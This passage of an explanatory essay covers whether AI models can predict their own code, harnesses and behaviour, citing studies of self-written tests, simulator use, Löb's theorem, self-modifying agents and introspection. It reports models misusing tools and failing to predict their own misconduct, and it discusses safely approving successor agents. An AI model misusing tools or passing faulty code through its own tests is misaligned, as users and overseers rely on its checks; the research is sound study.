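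How far this applies to self-execution depends on where the expected answers come from. In the experiments by Maimon and colleagues, they come from the problem statement, and the model predicting the output never sees the problem, so a misreading of it can't affect the prediction. If the code's writer thought that f should multiply by 2 instead of 3, an accurate simulation would give a wrong output and expose the mistake.

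A model that checks its code by predicting the output could still miss a bug if the same mistake about Python affects both the code and the prediction. Suppose a problem requires rounding halves up and gives 3 as the expected answer for 2.5. A model that has wrongly learned that Python's round function rounds this way will use it in the solution, predict that round(2.5) returns 3, and accept the code because the prediction matches the expected answer. Python actually rounds halves to the nearest even number, so round(2.5) returns 2.

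The paper's comparison of a model's own code with other models' code shows no sign that such mistakes are common, but it can't rule them out. The version of CWM trained only to predict got 86.1% of outputs right on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, close to its scores in the self-execution comparison. If models were much worse at simulating their own code, these scores would probably differ clearly. But the two sets of programs may differ in difficulty, and a high overall score could hide a low score on the few programs whose faults come from a false belief about Python. The small gap between choosing code by simulating it and choosing code by running it is better evidence that such mistakes are uncommon, because a simulator that usually took faulty code to be correct would choose badly.

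### When the model also writes the tests

Outside programming contests, a model may have no expected answers to check against, and it often has to write its own tests. If it misreads the task, it can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, so the wrong code passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which two things fail together from the same cause. The paper adds that having a second agent write the tests in a separate context may not remove the problem if both agents use the same underlying model.

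Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured part of this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty solutions from five models and had the same models write tests. The tests found about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same session, after the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new session from the problem description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step about the code before writing the tests did not eliminate the difference.

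The main cause seems to be wrong expected answers. Tests written from the description alone found the most faults, though they often ran the faulty part of the code less than other tests did. Tests written by a model that had seen the code seem more often to have reached the fault but expected the wrong result. Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues left out faults that were easy to find. The study also doesn't show how many of the faults missed by the description-only tests were hard to find, and how many were missed because the model misread the description the same way twice.

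*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives some idea of how often a model repeats the same mistake. It had models turn problem descriptions into formal specifications, which are precise logical statements of what a program should do. Among pairs of wrong specifications for the same problem, 25.2% were wrong in exactly the same way on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. Writing the two specifications in different formal languages lowered these figures to 21.9% and 5.7%.

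In the example of 100 solutions, the checker would accept 13 wrong solutions if a quarter of the faults were shared, and between 7 and 8 if a tenth were. These numbers may be too low for a checker that has already seen the code, and too high for one that starts afresh, because the study counted only pairs in which both specifications were wrong, and a second attempt is often right. Using a different model as the checker might help, but Gu and colleagues found that one model's plausible faults were about as hard for other models to detect as for the model itself.

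### Whether agents make good use of predictions

In the methods of Maimon and colleagues, a fixed procedure determines when the model simulates its code and what it does with the result. An agent doing ordinary work has to decide both for itself. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make these decisions well on tasks that don't involve code. Nine models that can process images played two puzzle games, found their way through rooms and controlled a robot arm. They could try each move in a simulator before making it.

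The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate, but six of the nine models did worse on average when they had access to it. The changes in average success rate ranged from −8 to +2 points. GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of its attempts and improved from 47% to 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of its attempts and fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues made the models simulate every move, average performance fell on every task.

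Some models kept making new plans without acting on them, and others got stuck in loops. The models also tended to use a simulator to confirm a single guess. This worked when the guess was right, but a plausible result could make a model more confident in a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several options and comparing the results. Maimon and colleagues' results fit this advice, because choosing among ten separate solutions worked better than repairing one over up to ten turns. They suggest that repair explores too little because the model keeps adjusting its first idea.

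The models that Qian and colleagues tested were not trained to use the simulator, and all of them are old by the standards of late 2026. Training may make a large difference. On CodeContests, the repair procedure lowered the score of Meta's CWM by about five points, but it raised the score of the version trained for the procedure by about five points over its first attempts. Qian and colleagues also propose training, with rewards for simulations that give the agent new information and penalties for calling the simulator too often.

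## What limits any system that predicts itself?

When a model predicts the output of a solution it has written, running that solution does not involve running the model. Two other kinds of code might also count as the model's own, and running either of them does involve running the model. One is the harness, the software that calls the model, carries out its commands and keeps its notes. The other is the model itself, meaning its weights and the computation that turns a prompt into text. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, makes nearly the same distinction between the code an agent writes, the infrastructure its developers supply and the abilities inside the model.

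### What traces can teach about each

Traces teach most about code that the model wrote, which is usually ordinary Python much like the training data. A harness is often a Python program too, and at its center is a loop that repeats something like this:

```
def step(history):
    reply = model(history)
    result = run_command(reply)
    return history + [reply, result]
```

Much of the code around such a loop, like a counter that stops the agent after 50 calls, is easy to trace, but the two lines in the middle of `step` are harder. After the call to the model, the new state contains whatever the model wrote, so predicting the state requires predicting the model's output. After the command runs, the state contains the command's output, which depends on files, other programs and the network. CWM's traces leave out global variables and side effects, so a trace of `step` would show the command's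 output but not any file the command deleted.

The agent sessions in CWM's training data fill part of this gap because they record commands and a real environment's responses. But *CWM* reports that the agent in those sessions was either Llama 3 70B or Qwen3-235B, so CWM learned which commands those two models tend to issue, and its own commands may differ.

A language model can learn almost nothing about its own weights from execution traces. The program that runs the model is short, but nearly all the work is arithmetic on very large arrays, and Python's usual libraries print only a summary of a large array. The arithmetic is also far too long to write out in full. Each new token takes CWM roughly 32 billion multiplications, about one per parameter. At one token per multiplication, the trace would be about 240,000 times longer than the longest text CWM can handle. The general reason, given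 in *Embedded Agency*, is that a self-model exact in every detail would have to be as big as the whole system.

A model has a shortcut for predicting itself that it lacks for other programs. To learn how it would answer a prompt, we can give it the prompt and read the answer. The shortcut fails when the outcome depends on the prediction.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose that predict is a program that answers questions about what other programs return. It could be a language model with a few lines of Python around it. Here is a function that consults it:

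```
def contrary():
    if predict("What does contrary() return?") == 1:
        return 0
    return 1
```

The argument that predict must be wrong about this function takes four steps:

1. Assume that predict always gives an answer, and always the same answer to the same question.
2. If the answer is 1, contrary returns 0, so the answer is wrong.
3. If the answer is anything else, contrary returns 1, so the answer is wrong.
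4. There are no other cases, so predict is wrong about contrary.

This is a diagonal argument, named for a table with a row for each predictor and a column for each predictor's contrary function, in which these errors lie along the diagonal. Turing's proof about halting has the same form, using a program that halts exactly when the predictor predicts that it runs forever. The four steps don't depend on how `predict` works, so more parameters or better traces would not prevent the errors.

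The assumption in step 1 matters because if predict tries to find the answer by running contrary, contrary calls predict, which runs contrary again, and neither finishes. *Embedded Agency* describes the same endless loop between two agents that each simulate the other.

Like any other program, contrary has a definite output. A predictor that contrary does not call can compute the output of predict and give the opposite answer. For a language model, the limit therefore applies to one particular prediction, not to the whole model. If contrary uses CWM's single-step prediction, CWM might still predict contrary's output correctly by writing a full trace, because the trace can include the single-step prediction and what contrary does with it. Someone could then write a new function that contradicts the full-trace prediction instead.

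Sampling weakens the result a little. Suppose the model answers 1 with probability q, independently each time, and 0 otherwise. Then `contrary` returns 1 with probability 1 − q, and a separate prediction by the same model matches it with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability peaks at one half when q is one half, whereas a model that always gives the same answer is always wrong. Game theory also uses randomness in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can't exploit a player who picks each move a third of the time. *Embedded Agency* describes reflective oracles, imaginary machines that can answer questions about machines like themselves because they randomize whenever a definite answer would contradict itself. Reasoners built on them need unlimited computing power.

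Few programmers would deliberately write a program that does the opposite of what the model predicts, but a useful harness can come close. Suppose a harness asks the model whether a job will run out of memory and gives the job more memory whenever the model predicts that it will. The warnings are useful, but they nearly always turn out false. If the model gives each of 100 such jobs an 80% chance of failure and two fail, the model will look badly calibrated, even if 80 of the jobs would have failed without the extra memory.

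### The same trap for credences

A predictor might try to avoid the trap by giving a probability instead of an answer. The function can be changed to suit:

```
def contrary2():
    if credence("contrary2() returns 1") < 0.5:
        return 1
    return 0
```

A credence below 0.5 makes the claim true, and a credence of 0.5 or more makes it false. The credence is therefore always off by at least 0.5, so its Brier score can't be better than that of a constant 50% prediction.

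Calibration also fails if the credence stays fixed. If a model gives 0.5 to a thousand functions of this kind, all thousand will return 0, and if it gives 0.49, all thousand will return 1. The model would look calibrated only if it gave credences slightly above 0.5 and slightly below 0.5 about equally often.

In a market that meets the logical induction criterion, prices act as credences. Suppose such a market prices a series of claims, one for each day, and each claim is true exactly when its price on that day is below 80 cents. If the price settled at 60 cents, every share would pay out a dollar, so traders would buy and push the price up. If it settled at 90 cents, no share would pay out, so traders would sell and push the price down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents, and that the same holds for any other threshold that is a fraction between 0 and 1.

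The amount each trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price, so a trader can't buy heavily just below 80 cents and sell heavily just above it. Because of this restriction, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on. It is below 80 cents about 80% of the time, in the sense that the running share of true claims keeps returning to 80%.

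The market can hold reasonable credences about claims that refer to its own credences, where ordinary logic runs into versions of the liar paradox. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that it learns to describe its own prices. If a pattern such as "today's price for this claim is between 60 and 70 cents" holds day after day, the market becomes nearly certain of it, with an error that shrinks over time.

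Thinking longer does not make the contrary claims any more predictable. A price of 0.8 on claims that come true 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the market can't improve on it. But anyone who sees the price to enough decimal places knows whether the claim is true. The if statement in contrary2 can depend on those decimal places too, because it switches from one result to the other at 0.5 and uses the model's probability at the full precision the computer stores.

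*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same results, adds that the algorithm does not decide what to think about. The market's guarantee about self-prediction, like its other guarantees, concerns only the long run, so it describes what good credences about oneself would look like but gives no reason to think that a trained network has them.

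### Why a system can't vouch for its own proofs

Predicting oneself also matters for trust. Suppose an AI system acts only after proving that the action is safe, and its developers want it to approve a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The system can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because if it could foresee them all, the successor would add little. *Robust Delegation* (2018), an essay by Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to visiting a new city. People plan the driving route beforehand and trust themselves to work out their individual steps later.

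So the system has to reason in general terms that the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe. The second step causes the trouble.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. Write □P for "the system can prove P". The theorem says that if the system proves □P → P, then it also proves P. It might seem that a reliable system should be able to prove □P → P for every statement, since this only says that its proofs can be relied on. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. The argument runs as follows:

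1. Suppose the system proves □P → P. Using a technique of Gödel's, construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if the system can prove S, then P".
2. If the system can prove S, it can prove "if S is provable, then P". It can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of P.
3. The system can follow step 2 itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
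4. It also proves "if P is provable, then P", which was the assumption. So it proves "if S is provable, then P".
5. But that is S. The system has now proved S, so S is provable, and P follows from step 4.

If a system could prove that any proof it found of "0 = 1" would be reliable, it would prove that 0 equals 1. Similarly, it can prove that a successor's proof of "action 17 is safe" would be reliable only if it can already prove that the action is safe without the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) encountered this problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, while studying agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

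One way around this limit is to give each successor a weaker formal system, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one reliable. Each generation then loses some of its power to prove things, so the series has to stop. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to the draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, instead gives every agent in the chain the same unusual formal system. In effect, every agent also has the same standard for action. The standard appears to get stricter for later agents, but it depends on quantities with no definite value. According to the paper, a more conventional solution probably doesn't exist.

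Trusting successors without good reason also causes problems. MIRI's essay describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task every day because its future self can do it tomorrow. According to the essay, results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for "good enough". The obstacle also affects reasoning other than proofs about successors. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and it proposes two replacements.

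Self-prediction is less limited for a system that assigns credences than for one that must prove its claims. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market whose prices act as credences. They show that, roughly, given that the later price of a claim will be above 80%, the market's credence in that claim is already about 80% or more. They had to blur the information about the later price, because exact information brings back the self-reference problem. Take the claim "my later credence in this claim will be below 80%". If the later credence will be above 80%, the claim is false, so credence in it given that information should be near 0. The market also comes to assign high credence to the claim that no contradiction in arithmetic will turn up within any computable length of search, although it can't prove that none exists.

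Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome according to their own beliefs. If outcomes depend only on outward behavior, an agent that chooses its whole plan of behavior at once never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself, because some plan without self-modification produces the same behavior. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance has no later self to trust.

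Demski and colleagues' result for an agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic but needs a strong assumption. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red before, it will press red again, although pressing green twice would earn more. Demski and colleagues have to assume that such traps don't occur, and they say such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

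### Systems that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite would increase its expected success. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that no feasible version existed until capable language-model agents arrived. Those later systems do not require a proof before they change their code.

The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks some of them as parents, and each parent edits the code of its own harness to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents and keeps those that qualify. The agents don't edit the weights of the language model inside them, and they can't edit the process that maintains the archive and chooses the parents.

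According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents (2026) and Gödel Agent (2025) can also change the procedure by which they modify themselves. Gödel Agent does this by replacing parts of its program while the program runs, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools during a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes that agents share what they have learned.

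Testing a change avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the need for self-prediction, but it only shows how the new agent did on the tests. Chance can also inflate a score. Suppose 20 variants each solve exactly half of all problems of some kind, and each is tested on 500 such problems. The best of the 20 will typically score about four percentage points above its true level. MIRI's essay calls this regressional Goodhart, the predictable disappointment that comes from picking the top scorer on an imperfect measure. Fu and colleagues list as an open problem how to build harnesses that improve themselves without losing abilities they already had.

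A trace-trained model might screen proposed changes before they are tested. It could probably predict how a new function would shorten a given history. But to predict whether the change improves the agent, it would have to predict its own replies to the shortened history.

### Do models know what they would do?

The evidence on whether models can predict themselves comes from ordinary language models. Binder and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second model predicted it. This suggests that the first model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer can't get from its behavior.

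Other researchers have questioned that reading. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways unrelated to introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models predict other models better the more similar the two are. A model is most similar to itself, and that similarity accounted for its whole advantage in predicting itself. The paper still concludes that models model themselves better than they model others, but says these results don't show that a model observes its own processing.

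For a model predicting its harness, a correct prediction of its next reply is just as useful whether it comes from introspection or similarity. The source matters more for stated confidence. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* compared models' judgments about sentences, such as whether they are grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. If the same is true of code, that is another reason not to read a stated percentage as the probability in a model's traces.

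Some tests of introspection may not require self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that in the tests it studied, a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of the input did as well as the model itself. The paper also describes a better-controlled experiment, in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for each attribute of the options, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each one. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50, while models without that training couldn't guess them. The trained models had evidently learned something about themselves, though they might have stored it as a fact during training.

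Explanations of particular answers give the most positive results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well an explanation of a model's answer helps others predict that model's behavior. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage could come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first, also had the advantage.

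Models are much worse at predicting their general conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, such as whether they caved in to pushback or misused a tool, and asked them to predict their own rates. The correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but was just as high, at 0.28, when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did. More capable models showed no clear improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

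Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior. The models learned some narrow self-predictions, but these did not carry over to much else, and the training changed the behavior they were supposed to predict. A prediction can go out of date in this way even without a contrary function, because training a model to predict itself slightly changes the model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. The studies disagree partly because they test different things. A model can predict its answer to one prompt by working out the answer, but predicting how often it will give in to pressure requires knowing about many answers at once. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate predictions alone are unlikely to settle the question, and that researchers need evidence from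 inside the model that the behavior and the model's report of it share a cause.

### Do results about ideal reasoners apply to trained networks?

One objection is that these theorems describe systems nobody builds. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to agents that require proof, but the agents in *Darwin Godel Machine* run tests instead. Logical induction needs impractical amounts of computation. In a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one participant thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", very different from a system designed for safety from the ground up.

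*Embedded Agency* replies with a story in which a programmer complains that no one could ever run a theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also affects programs people do run. The 2017 account of logical induction adds that engineers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate those systems to algorithms that provably behave well. But *Embedded Agency* concedes that idealization can sometimes make a model too different from what it is meant to explain.

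The diagonal argument holds for any program that answers questions, including a language model behind a Python function, so it doesn't depend on idealization. A milder version of the problem can arise unintentionally, as with the harness that adds memory after a warning, and greater capability does not remove it.

Löb's theorem applies in fewer cases. A system can use a proof checker to confirm that a change to its harness leaves the permission checks intact. It proves that claim directly, without needing the general principle that whatever it proves is true. The theorem becomes an obstacle only when a system must approve, in advance, a successor whose later proofs it can't inspect. Current self-modifying agents don't face this obstacle because they approve changes one at a time, based on tests.
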